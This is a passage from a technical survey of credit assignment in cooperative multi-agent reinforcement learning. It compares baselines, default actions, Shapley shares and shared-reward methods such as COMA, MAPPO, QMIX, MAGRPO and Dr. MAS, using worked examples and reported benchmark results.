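Some tasks need no critic because trying a different action takes almost no computation. In *Fast Sequence Generation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a network that writes all the words of an image caption at once. They treated each word position as an agent and used the caption's similarity to human captions as the team reward. In their example, the network writes "a girl girl riding a bike". The caption scores fairly well, so a shared reward would reinforce the second "girl" along with the other words. To compute the baseline for that position, the program swaps in the position's most likely words one at a time, scores each new sentence, and averages the scores, weighted by the words' probabilities.

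Before this training, the network scored 115.5 on CIDEr, a standard measure of caption quality. Training with no baseline left it at 115.2. Using a moving average of past rewards as the baseline raised it to 116.1, and using the score of the network's most likely caption raised it to 121.2. Those two baselines are the same for every position. The own-average baseline, which differs between positions, raised the score to 124.0. In English-to-German translation, the own-average baseline raised the BLEU score from 18.46 by 5.23 points, while training without a baseline raised it by 1.66.

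The program did not need to average over many words. Replacing each word with the most likely one for its position scored 123.7 on captions, and in translation it did as well as averaging over five words. After its initial training, the network put most of the probability on one word, so its average behaviour was nearly the same as its usual action. In such cases, an own-average baseline reduces to an ordinary default action that the policy, rather than the designer, chooses.

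### The baseline with the least variance

An agent's adjustments vary both because its teammates' actions vary and because the agent itself tries different actions. Kuba and colleagues proved that, with an accurate critic, COMA's baseline removes the number of agents from their bound on the extra variance that teammates cause. But the variance from the agent's own actions remains, and it can be large when a rare action matters a lot. They therefore looked for the baseline that minimizes the variance of the adjustments.

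The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so it has a single minimum, at

b* = Σ π_i(a′) w(a′) Q(a′) / Σ π_i(a′) w(a′).

Here Q(a′) is the critic's value for action a′ with the teammates' actions held fixed, and w(a′) is the squared length of the gradient of log π_i(a′), which measures how far one trial of that action moves the policy. COMA's average is the special case in which w is the same for every action. In a softmax policy, the usual kind when actions are discrete, w(a′) is 1 + Σπ² − 2π(a′), summed over all actions in the middle term, so rare actions get more weight than their probabilities alone would give them. This formula uses only the gradient at the policy's output layer, which keeps the calculation manageable in a large network.

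With only two actions, the formula swaps their probabilities. For example, suppose agent 1 is beside an idle teammate and works 80% of the time, with values of 9 for working and 0 for idling. COMA's baseline is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, but the optimal baseline is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. The agent's preference for working changes by 0.2 times the reward after a trial of working and by −0.8 times the reward after a trial of idling.

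| Baseline | Shift after working | Shift after idling | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMA's, 7.2 | 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36 | −0.8 × −7.2 = 5.76 | 1.44 |
| Optimal, 1.8 | 0.2 × 7.2 = 1.44 | −0.8 × −1.8 = 1.44 | 1.44 |

Both baselines move the policy equally far on average, but with the optimal one the policy shifts the same way whichever action the agent tries. If the teammate works half the time, as before, the variance of the shift falls from about 3.0 to 0.64. However, the teammate noise in the reward itself rises from 4 to 13, so the better baseline depends on the learner. An agent that keeps a record of what each action earned benefits from low teammate noise, while one that shifts its policy after each trial does better with b*.

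Kuba and colleagues give an example with three actions, which have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values of 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 11.7, while the optimal one is about 43.7 because it gives much more weight to the rare but high-value third action. They report a variance of 1,015 with COMA's baseline and 673 with the optimal one. The same calculation with no baseline gives about 1,320.

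The optimal baseline also helped in training. It improved COMA on the easy StarCraft maps, the only ones for which the paper reports COMA's results. Adding it to a multi-agent version of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, raised the share of games won on one hard map from zero to 90%. That figure probably overstates the benefit over PPO as normally used, because the paper left out PPO's usual way of estimating advantages to keep the comparison even. In simulated robots with a separate agent for each group of joints, the baseline reduced the spread in the size of the adjustments by only about 3% to 9%, compared with 67% on one of the StarCraft maps, but performance still improved on most of the robot tasks.

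### Continuous actions

COMA's critic lists one value per action, which is impossible when the action is a steering angle or a motor force. Foerster and colleagues suggested estimating the average from a sample of actions drawn from the policy. An alternative, mentioned earlier, is to draw the default from the agent's past actions. Huang (2027) calls this method SAFE in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*. It picks one action at random from the agent's experience buffer, a store of what the agent did earlier in training, and uses the critic to estimate what the team could expect if the agent took that action now. In one driving task, the defaults of two cars moved from roughly straight ahead to a slight left turn over 100,000 episodes, as the cars learned to steer around oncoming traffic.

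Huang tested SAFE on a simulated highway where two to seven cars drove close together towards one or two obstacle vehicles. The table shows how often the trained cars crashed.

| Controlled cars | Obstacle vehicles | SAFE | Best rival | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.9% | 4.8% | 85.9% |
| 3 | 2 | 6.7% | 75.9% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 8.2% | 98.1% | 100% |
| 7 | 2 | 9.1% | 29.3% | 42.3% |

These figures are weak evidence about the choice of default. SAFE set the steering angle directly, while the rivals designed for discrete actions could only change lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing, and small steering errors cause crashes in this task. Three of the five rivals learned stable policies with two cars, but none did with three or more, and Huang attributes COMA's apparent improvement with seven cars to chance. Each method also had only three training runs.

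A more relevant comparison used three cars and only methods that controlled the steering angle. SAFE did better than a fixed default of steering straight ahead, a default equal to the mean of 32 past actions, a version of COMA that sampled from the policy, and a central critic with no baseline. Huang argues that sampled COMA did poorly because defaults drawn from the policy bias the gradient. In Huang's explanation, the critic has seen too few examples of the sampled actions, and the expected value of the baseline is not zero.

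The claim about bias is wrong as it stands. A baseline can have any expected value, as long as its product with the gradient of log π_i averages to zero. This happens whenever the program draws the default independently of the action the agent took. Suppose an agent works 80% of the time and the critic returns any number b for the sampled default. Subtracting b changes the agent's preference for working by −0.2b on the 80% of occasions when it works and by +0.8b on the 20% when it idles, so the changes average to zero. Kuba and colleagues prove the general result, including for continuous actions. Huang's own proof that SAFE is unbiased assumes only that the default does not depend on the agent's current action, so it also applies to defaults drawn from the policy.

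Counting the agent's actual action as one of the K samples in the average introduces some bias. It multiplies the expected adjustment by 1 − 1/K but does not change its direction. Errors in the critic's value for the action the agent took also bias the gradient, whatever the baseline.

A better argument for using past actions is that a critic's estimates for unfamiliar actions may be very wrong. Such errors in the baseline cancel on average, but they add noise. The buffer contains only actions the agent has tried. However, SAFE draws from the whole buffer regardless of the situation, so the critic may have to evaluate a sharp left turn on a busy road when the agent has only ever made one on an empty road.

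Huang found that one sampled default worked better than averaging the critic's values over 30 to 100 of them. This is hard to explain. Averaging leaves the expected baseline the same and makes it less random, so it should have helped, or at least done no harm. SAFE's advantage over the central critic with no baseline is also puzzling. SAFE's policies are deterministic, and the standard way to train such a policy is to follow the slope of the critic's value as the steering angle changes. A baseline that does not depend on the angle has no slope, so it does not affect the update. If SAFE trains its policies this way, its updates are the same as those of the central critic it outperformed, and the default cannot explain the difference.

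## Averaging over teams of every size with Shapley shares

A removal default gives no credit to either of two workers who could each have finished the job alone. Shapley shares avoid this by also counting what each agent adds to smaller teams. If the agents join the team one at a time, each can be credited with what its arrival adds to the team reward. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) explains that an agent's Shapley share is the average of this credit over all possible orders of joining. Whichever of the two workers arrives first gets credit for the whole job and the other gets none, so on average each gets half.

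Shapley shares always add up to what the team gained. In all three versions of the ten-unit job described earlier, each worker's share is 5. Two agents who add the same amount to every possible team get equal shares, and an agent who adds nothing to any team gets nothing. Only Shapley's rule has all these properties and also gives each agent the same total whether one divides the gains from two jobs separately or together. This makes it a natural choice when the rewards are real money, or when people want to know who deserves credit for a result.

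The formula is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ], summed over every group S that does not include agent i.

Here n is the size of the team, |S| is the size of the group S, and v(S) is the team reward when only the members of S take part. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before agent i. In a team of three, an agent's contribution has a weight of 1/3 when it arrives first, 1/3 when it arrives last, and 1/6 for each teammate that could be the only one to arrive before it.

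In practice the whole team is usually present, so nobody observes v(S) for smaller groups. The designer therefore has to choose default actions for the absent agents and define v(S) as the team reward when they take those actions. A Shapley share is then an average of difference rewards, most of them computed with some teammates also taking their default actions. For the team of 20 air traffic agents, computing exact Shapley shares would take 2^20 simulator runs per learning step, or about a million, compared with 21 for ordinary difference rewards.

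### Why a second worker joins in

In the earlier example, the team earns 0, 9 or 8 when zero, one or two agents work. The default action is "idle". If both agents work, the first to arrive adds 9 and the second adds −1, so each agent gets 4, its average over the two orders. If agent 1 idles while agent 2 works, agent 1 adds nothing in either order and gets 0, and agent 2 gets 9. Agent 1 therefore prefers to work, although this lowers the team reward from 9 to 8.

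Agent 1 gains 4 when the team reward falls by 1 and agent 2's share falls by 5. Because the shares add up to the team reward, agent 1's baseline is agent 2's share. This baseline depends on what agent 1 does, so Shapley shares are not order-preserving.

The default action also matters more for a Shapley share than for a difference reward. Agent 1's gain from working is an average of two gains, one calculated with the teammate's real action and one with the teammate's default action.

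| Agent 1's gain from working instead of idling | Teammate works | Teammate idles |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward, or a difference reward with any default | −1 | +9 |
| Shapley share, default "idle" | +4 | +9 |
| Shapley share, default "work" | −1 | +4 |

The default "work" ranks the actions correctly here, but it can fail in the opposite direction. If a second worker lowered the team reward by 10 instead of 1, agent 1's gain from working beside an idle teammate would be (−10 + 9)/2 = −0.5. Both agents would then idle, leaving the job undone.

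With "idle" as the default, the surplus effort can use up most of what the team earns. Suppose any one agent can finish a job worth 10, and each participant uses up 2 of the team's reward. The team does best with one participant, which leaves 8. With k participants, each one's share is 10/k − 2, so a fourth agent still gains 0.5 by joining, even though this leaves the team with only 2. This incentive to work may be useful when idleness is the bigger danger, and one method for language models uses a Shapley-inspired influence score to counter lazy agents.

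### Balancing the budget or keeping the best plan stable

Game theorists have studied this trade-off in problems where each agent chooses which resources to use, as in *Distributed Welfare Games* (Marden and Wierman, 2013). They look for reward rules that guarantee a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. A rule is budget-balanced if the rewards add up to the value produced. In *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control*, Marden and Wierman (2009) proved that no budget-balanced rule can also guarantee that the team's best arrangement is an equilibrium. They get around this by letting rewards depend on extra information, which they call a state.

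The table compares three rules that Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman discuss.

| Rule | Budget-balanced | Always has an equilibrium | Best arrangement is always an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split among participants | Yes | No | No |
| Shapley share | Yes | Yes | No |
| Marginal contribution (removal default) | No | Yes | Yes |

The equilibria in the last two rows exist because both rules have a potential, which Yamamoto defines as a single function that changes by the same amount as an agent's own reward whenever that agent alone changes its action. If agents with finitely many options improve their rewards one at a time, the potential rises at every step, so they must eventually stop. For marginal contributions, the potential is the team reward itself, but for Shapley shares it is a different function. In the example with "idle" as the default, the Shapley potential is 0,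 9 and 13 for zero, one and two workers, so the agents settle on two workers even though the team reward is highest with one.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that if a budget-balanced rule guarantees an equilibrium whatever resources and choices the agents have, it must be a Shapley rule, possibly with unequal weights or a fixed priority among agents. Priority can fix the small example if agent 2 always counts as arriving first, because agent 1 then gets −1 for joining in and stays out. But if agent 2 could also do a second job worth 8 that agent 1 cannot do, agent 2 would still take the first job for 9, and the team would earn 9 instead of 17.

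They also report that, under weighted Shapley rules, even the best equilibrium can be worth only half of what the team could achieve. For example, suppose each of a hundred agents can either join one large job, which is worth 100 and needs only one agent, or do a small job of its own worth 0.99. However many agents join the large job, each one's share is at least 1, so all of them join it and the team earns 100 instead of about 198. Under marginal contributions, each agent would get 0 while sharing the large job, so all but one would leave.

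Marden and Roughgarden are more favourable to Shapley shares in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, where they write that these shares frequently give near-optimal equilibria. However, *Compensation Design* (2026) finds that when agents have private costs of taking part and payments must stay within a budget, a standard Shapley-based rule may have no equilibrium in which each agent makes a definite choice. The budget limit must contribute to this, because with private costs alone, subtracting them from the potential would give a new potential, which ensures such an equilibrium.

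### Estimating the shares with a critic

*Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) brought Shapley shares to neural-network agents. The method draws a random group of teammates, and a critic estimates what the agent adds to that group. The critic takes the situation and the group's actions as input, with zeros in place of the absent agents' actions. The agent's estimated share is the average of these estimates over several random groups.

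The team reward is the only score available, so training adjusts the critics until the estimated shares add up to it. Many divisions have the same total, and this step doesn't ensure that the critics learn the right one. As evidence that the credit was fair, Wang and colleagues report that predators closer to their prey received more credit, with a correlation of 0.32 compared with 0.13 for COMA. In a traffic simulation, cars trained with the method avoided collisions in 87.0% of the hardest episodes, compared with 85.3% for COMA. In the easiest version, the method did slightly worse than another method.

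A team can miss its highest reward when each agent maximizes its own share, even in games where larger groups gain more, contrary to the paper's claim. Suppose agent 1 can choose a method that produces 5 alone and 6 with a partner, or one that produces nothing alone and 8 with the partner. The partner produces nothing alone. Agent 1's share is (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5 with the first method and (0 + 8)/2 = 4 with the second, so it chooses the first, and the team gets 6 instead of 8.

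*Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) presents a later method that trains a single central critic, as COMA does. To estimate what an agent adds, the method replaces the actions of a random set of teammates with a default, then replaces the agent's action too, and compares the critic's two predictions. The default is a list of zeros, which was chosen "for convenience" and need not match any action a unit can take. Five random sets per agent at each step were enough for stable results.

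Li and colleagues tested the method on battles in StarCraft II. On one hard map it won 90% of games, compared with 80% for QPD, a method with the same critic but a different way of dividing credit, and 3% for COMA. On the hardest map it won 20%, compared with 5% for QPD. But when each side also had a colossus, a powerful unit that everybody should attack first, it won only 60%, compared with 72% for QPD and 90% for the best method. They attribute this to the map requiring individual skill more than cooperation. They tested the method without Shapley averaging only on three easy maps, where the averaging helped on two, so it is unclear how much the averaging contributed on the hard maps.

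In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026), Li, Lee and Bareinboim also treat a single agent's successive actions as the players. They prove that rewarding the agent with the resulting shares does not change its best policy. The agent collects every share, so there is no other agent to take credit from. The default must still be chosen, and they suggest random actions, a fixed reference policy or the agent's own policy. They use the agent's own policy in training.

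### SHARP and other methods for language models

*Who Deserves the Reward?* presents SHARP, which trains a single language model to act as both a planner and the workers that search the web or run code for it. The team reward is 1 if the planner's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. SHARP computes a worker's credit by masking that worker's output, obtaining the answer the team would have given without it, and subtracting that answer's score from the actual score. In one example, the question is what percentage of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. The planner gives the correct answer, 92%, when it has a worker's search results and 85% when it doesn't, so that worker's credit is 1.

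Despite the Shapley name, this is a difference reward with a removal default. SHARP masks one worker at a time and does not average over smaller teams, so two workers who find the same fact both get a credit of 0. The worker's full reward is 0.9 times the team reward plus 0.9 times its credit, with a small extra term for valid tool calls. Leaving out that term, the possible rewards are:

| Team's real answer | Right without the worker | Wrong without the worker |
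|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Wrong | −0.9 | 0 |

In both columns, a right answer is worth 1.8 more than a wrong one. So as long as the masked answer does not depend on what the worker did, the worker's reward, unlike a true Shapley share, is order-preserving.

The planner's incentives are less sound. Its credit is a constant λ times the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. Suppose each worker independently finds a necessary fact 80% of the time, and one success is enough. Adding a second worker raises the team's chance of a right answer from 80% to 96%. But when both succeed, neither gets credit, and when only one does, the average credit is one half. The planner's expected reward is 0.72 + 0.72λ with one worker and 0.864 + 0.144λ with two, so the less reliable one-worker plan has the higher expected reward whenever λ is above 0.25.

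SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks, about 6% higher than the 30.81 for MATPO, which trains a planner and workers on the shared reward alone. The paper's headline gains of 23.66% over single agents and 14.05% over teams are relative to averages of several baselines, some of them untrained. The largest gain over MATPO was on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, where the score rose from 47.00 to 50.76, or seven or eight more correct answers out of 200. Giving credit only to the planner raised the score from 47.00 to 47.60, and giving it only to the workers raised it to 48.00.

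The extra evaluations raised the training time per batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds, although the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question. The share of worker calls with positive credit rose from 11.03% to 12.96%, and the share with negative credit fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. The remaining calls, about 83%, made no difference when masked alone. The paper suggests that many of these calls could be redundant, but masking one worker at a time cannot show whether a call was useless or another worker made up for its absence.

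Some of the "harmful" calls may also have been good work. On a question about which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781, a worker correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist, and the team lost the point. Without that worker, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which was evidently the benchmark's expected answer.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes full Shapley shares for successful runs. To simulate a smaller team, the program replays the transcript up to the first turn of an absent agent. From there the remaining agents write new messages, while the absent ones do nothing, have their messages masked or are replaced by a frozen reference model. The calculation is feasible for small teams, since three agents, such as a planner, a database agent and an analyst, have only eight possible groups. The paper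 reports no experiments.

The shares add up to the team's score minus what a team made up entirely of defaults would score. If frozen models alone would score 0.6 and the real team scores 0.85, the shares add up to 0.25. Yang and colleagues state that the shares add up to the team's full score, which holds only if the all-default team would score zero. Under the Shapley formula, two agents who each do the whole job split the credit equally, so an agent can earn half the reward by repeating what its teammate has already done. This contradicts Yang and colleagues' claim that an agent gets almost no credit for duplicating another's work.

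## Giving every agent the same team reward

All the baselines so far need an estimate of what the team would have earned if an agent had acted differently. A designer can avoid this estimate by giving every agent the team reward. Unlike a Shapley share, this reward is order-preserving by definition, and it removes the incentives to collude that marginal contributions can create.

With a shared team reward, the designer also doesn't have to choose a default action or risk errors in a counterfactual. The drawback is that each agent's reward varies with its teammates' actions, and this noise grows with the size of the team. Agents therefore need more trials to learn, but a designer with a fast simulator can often run them. In practice, the choice depends on whether the noise harms learning more than errors in the counterfactual would.

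### MAPPO: a shared reward and a central value estimate

Methods that use a shared reward usually still subtract a baseline, but one without a default action. One example is MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO that Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. MAPPO trains a policy network, which picks an agent's action from what that agent can see, and a value network, which predicts the team's future reward before anyone acts. Like COMA's critic, the value network can use information about the whole situation. An action's advantage is roughly the reward that followed minus the value network's prediction. MAPPO then updates the policy as COMA does, except that PPO removes the incentive to move it beyond a certain point in one update.

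MAPPO does not need to predict the value of individual actions, so it avoids an error that can distort COMA's learning. Suppose the teammates' actions are fixed, action A gives the team a reward of 10, action B gives it 9, and the agent picks each half the time. The last column shows the average change in the agent's preference for A.

| Method and estimate | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Average shift towards A |
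|---|---|---|---|
| COMA, accurate critic | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| COMA, critic values A at 8.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.125 |
| MAPPO, accurate prediction of 9.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| MAPPO, prediction of 7 | +3 | +2 | +0.25 |

COMA's critic undervalues A by 1.5, and the agent learns to prefer the worse action. MAPPO's prediction is off by 2.5, which adds noise, but the agent still learns in the right direction on average. In longer tasks, MAPPO is only partly protected from prediction errors because it mixes predictions of later rewards into its advantages.

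### VDN and QMIX: splitting the team's value

Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition networks (VDN) also train on the team reward alone. Each agent has a network that scores its possible actions. VDN adds up the scores of the actions the agents took, and training adjusts the networks until the sum predicts the team's future reward. Each agent can then take its highest-scoring action, because that also maximizes the sum.

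Nobody has to choose a default action, but predicting the team reward as the sum of the agents' scores implies a difference reward for every possible default. If agent 1's action scores 6 and the default scores 4, switching to the default lowers the predicted team reward by 2, whatever the teammates do.

A sum of the agents' scores cannot describe a team in which one agent's action affects the value of another's. QMIX therefore replaces the sum with a mixing network that combines the scores in more complicated ways. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) explains that the best joint action must still consist of each agent's own best action. QMIX ensures this with a monotonicity condition, under which raising one agent's score can never lower the predicted team reward.

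The condition rules out tasks in which an agent's better action depends on what its teammates choose at the same moment. The earlier example of two agents is one of these. Working is better for agent 1 if the teammate idles (9 against 0), but idling is better if the teammate works (9 against 8). If agent 1's score for working is the higher one, QMIX cannot predict less for two workers than for one. If its score for idling is at least as high, QMIX cannot predict less for no workers than for one. Here are the closest fits when all four combinations of actions are equally common in the training data:

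| | Both work | One works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual team reward | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| VDN's closest fit | 10.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| QMIX's closest fit | 8.67 | 8.67 | 0 |

QMIX comes much closer than VDN, but under both methods each agent scores working higher than not working, so both work and the team earns 8 instead of 9. The problem disappears if the agents act in turn and the second can see what the first has done, because the second agent's scores can then depend on the first agent's action.

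### How COMA compared

Papoudakis and colleagues tested nine methods on 25 cooperative tasks, tuning each method separately for each type of task. The table shows the best average score each method reached on six of these tasks. In the navigation task, agents spread out over a set of landmarks. In foraging, several agents may have to pick up an item together, and in the warehouse, robots earn a reward only when they deliver a shelf. Higher scores are better, so navigation scores are better when they are closer to zero.

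| Task | COMA | MAA2C | MAPPO | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (Spread) | −204.3 | −129.9 | −133.5 | −131.0 | −126.6 |
| StarCraft, 3s5z | 18.9 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 19.7 |
| StarCraft, corridor | 7.8 | 9.0 | 17.1 | 15.3 | 16.5 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 7.0 | 10.4 | 17.8 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| Foraging, 4 agents and 5 items | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots | 1.2 | 32.5 | 49.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

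MAA2C is the most informative comparison with COMA. It uses a central value estimate, as MAPPO does, but it doesn't limit each update or train repeatedly on the same data as PPO does. It scored higher than COMA on all 19 tasks outside the simple matrix games. VDN and QMIX also beat COMA on most tasks, even though COMA trained on ten times as much experience. The experimenters gave COMA more experience because it cannot reuse old data.

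The matrix games show a difficulty that neither approach removes. In the "climbing" game, the best pair of actions earns 11, but the team can lose 30 if one agent plays its half of the pair and the other doesn't. Over 25 rounds, a perfect team would earn 275. All nine methods averaged between 170 and 195, close to the 175 that a team earns by always playing a safer pair worth 7.

Yu and colleagues did not run COMA, and cite Papoudakis and colleagues for its poor results. Yu and colleagues' own experiments are evidence that a shared reward can do well against value decomposition. On the StarCraft map 27m_vs_30m, MAPPO won 93.8% of games and QMIX 39.1%, and in a football exercise with three attackers, MAPPO succeeded 88% of the time and QMIX 8%. The central value estimate mattered more in larger teams. In the card game Hanabi, a version of PPO whose value network received only local information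 matched MAPPO with two players (24.0 points against 23.9) but scored lower with five (20.8 against 23.0).

COMA also ranked near the bottom in a newer study, *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025), which tested eleven methods on harder cooperative tasks. In the easiest of three cooking tasks, MAA2C scored 287, MAPPO 280, COMA 0.2 and QMIX 0. In a task where four agents unlock rooms by standing on pressure plates, MAPPO scored −136, QMIX −211 and COMA −4,392. COMA was competitive only in navigation, where it scored −1,177 with four agents, between MAPPO's −971 and QMIX's −1,278. These four methods ran on default settings, so better tuning might have changed the gaps, although the study's preliminary tests suggested it would make no significant difference.

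### The default or the critic?

These results are strong evidence against using COMA as published, but much weaker evidence against its own-average default, because COMA and MAA2C differ in their critics as well as their baselines. COMA's critic must estimate the value of each action given the other agents' actions, while MAA2C's only has to predict how well the team will do from a given situation. COMA's prediction is harder, especially in the warehouse, where rewards are rare. Papoudakis and colleagues report "very high variance" in COMA's advantages, and suspect that large networks of this kind need more frequent rewards to learn.

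Earlier results also suggest that COMA's weakness lies in its critic. Kuba and colleagues' proof in favour of COMA's baseline holds only if the critic is accurate, and the same baseline did well in Guo and colleagues' caption experiments, which needed no critic. COMA also performed best in its original StarCraft tests, so the ranking can change with the implementation and the tasks.

Implementation affects results with the shared reward too. In one test, Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO did well when they left each batch of data whole but failed on every StarCraft map they selected when they split each batch into four parts. Comparing MAPPO with COMA therefore mixes the effects of the baseline and a better-tuned learning algorithm. A fair test of the default would use the same learner and compute both baselines exactly.

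This defence of the default is of limited use to a designer who cannot compute counterfactuals exactly. Such a designer needs a critic to use the default, and the shared reward was the better choice on most of these tasks.

### MAGRPO: one score for every message

Training a central critic for language models is especially difficult because each action is a whole message, and there are too many possible messages to list. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes such critics as resource-intensive and unstable at this scale. A popular way to train a single model without a critic is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and the program compares each attempt's score with the average.

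Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended this to teams in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, MAGRPO, the team makes several attempts at each task. For each turn, the program adds up the team rewards from that turn onwards and subtracts the average of this total across the attempts. Every agent then uses the result as the advantage of its own message. If four one-turn attempts earn 10, 6, 8 and 4, the average is 7 and the advantages are +3, −1, +1 and −3. Every message in the first attempt gets +3, including any that contributed nothing.

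In the coding experiments, one 3-billion-parameter model wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function, without seeing each other's work. The reward depended on the code's structure, syntax and test results, with a bonus if the main function used the helper properly. The table shows the percentage of tests passed on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and on a set chosen to suit cooperation.

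| Method | HumanEval | Cooperative problems |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair, working in parallel | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Untrained pair, working in sequence | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| Single 7-billion-parameter model, trained with GRPO | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| MAGRPO, several turns with error reports | 68.4 | 75.0 |

In a summarization task, the trained pair reached 94.5% of the maximum reward, up from 23.2% before training. However, the reward depended on simple measures such as the lengths of the two summaries, their shared vocabulary and the number of transition words, so the summaries may have improved much less than the score.

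These experiments show that two models can learn to cooperate from a shared score, but not that a shared score works better than individual credit, because none of the methods used for comparison assigned individual credit. It is also not always clear which of the trained coding models was contributing. In some cases the helper did the core work and the main function added a backup in case the helper failed. Both models would get the same advantage whether the program used the helper's code or the backup.

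Comparison with the group is less reliable in longer conversations because the attempts diverge after the first turn. A good second message may still get a negative advantage because the first one was poor. *MAS-OPD* (2026) raises this problem with applying GRPO to teams. The group average still does not favour one message over another, so the differences between conversations add noise rather than bias. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao et al., 2026) addresses the problem by grouping messages by agent and turn. It reports 96.0–99.5% accuracy on long planning tasks, compared with 14.0–47.0% for a single agent trained with reinforcement learning, but that difference also includes the benefit of having a team.

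Researchers still give every agent the same team reward. *DecArena* (November 2026) trains agents by comparing eight team attempts at a time and giving every decision in an attempt the same signal. Of the 84 works in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, ten use purely shared rewards and fifteen use hybrids, but the survey is selective, so these counts are weak evidence of how common each approach is in the field.

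### Dr. MAS: a separate average for each agent

GRPO usually also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Dr. MAS* that this can destabilize training when some agents take part more often than others. Suppose a team attempts a question eight times. Six attempts succeed without calling the search agent. The other two call it once each, and one of them succeeds. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The search agent's two messages get advantages of +0.38 and −2.65, so most of its training signal comes from the failure, although it succeeded as often as it failed.

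If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the whole group, and μ_k and σ_k those for the messages of agent k, the average squared size of the agent's adjustments grows roughly in proportion to

[σ_k² + (μ_k − μ)²] / σ².

In the example, the ratio is 3.6. Dr. MAS remedies this by using μ_k and σ_k for agent k's messages, which brings the ratio to 1. The search agent's advantages become +1 and −1.

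Feng and colleagues tested this on a solver and a verifier for math problems, and on a team of three agents that searched for information and answered questions. In the "shared" columns, one model played every role, while in the "separate" columns, each agent had its own model. Scores are percent accuracy, averaged over 16 tries per question.

| Task and model | Single agent, GRPO | Shared, GRPO | Shared, Dr. MAS | Separate, GRPO | Separate, Dr. MAS |
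|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Math, Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

The headline gains of 5.6% in math and 15.2% in search are relative, and equal about 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Most of the search gain comes from one setting, in which the team trained with ordinary GRPO stopped calling its search agent and its score fell to 28.0. Feng and colleagues attribute this to unusually large adjustments. In the other three search settings, the gain was 1 to 2.4 points.

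The math results fit this explanation less well. A solver and a verifier that take turns send nearly the same number of messages in each attempt, so their average rewards should be almost equal, yet the gains on math were 2.2 to 4.5 points. Some of the benefit may come from how Dr. MAS weights attempts. It counts an attempt once for every message the agent sent, so longer attempts weigh more in the agent's average.

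Feng and colleagues also tested the two changes separately in the search setting where training collapsed. Giving each agent its own mean raised accuracy from 28.0 to 39.1. Giving each its own standard deviation instead raised it to 42.9, almost as high as making both changes. The scale of the adjustments therefore mattered more than the baseline. MAGRPO would be less exposed to this problem because it does not divide by the standard deviation and all its agents respond at every turn.

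Dr. MAS gives each agent its own baseline without estimating what that agent contributed. If two agents send the same number of messages in every attempt, they get identical advantages, even if one does all the useful work. Feng and colleagues list credit assignment across agents and turns among the sources of instability that their method does not solve.

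## Does the default change agents' goals or only the noise in their rewards?

In a one-shot setting, where all agents act once at the same time and the task then ends, changing the default action changes the level and noise of an agent's reward but not which action is best for the agent. This is because the baseline cancels when the agent compares its own actions, as shown earlier. The same holds for whole teams and for several ways of learning, with a few exceptions that matter in practice.

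### The same equilibria under every default

An agent's best response is the action that earns it the most, given what its teammates do. Konda, Chandan and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games*, note that best responses stay the same when a designer replaces a reward with the agent's marginal contribution to it. The same is true of any other fixed default. In a Nash equilibrium every agent plays a best response, so the equilibria also stay the same.

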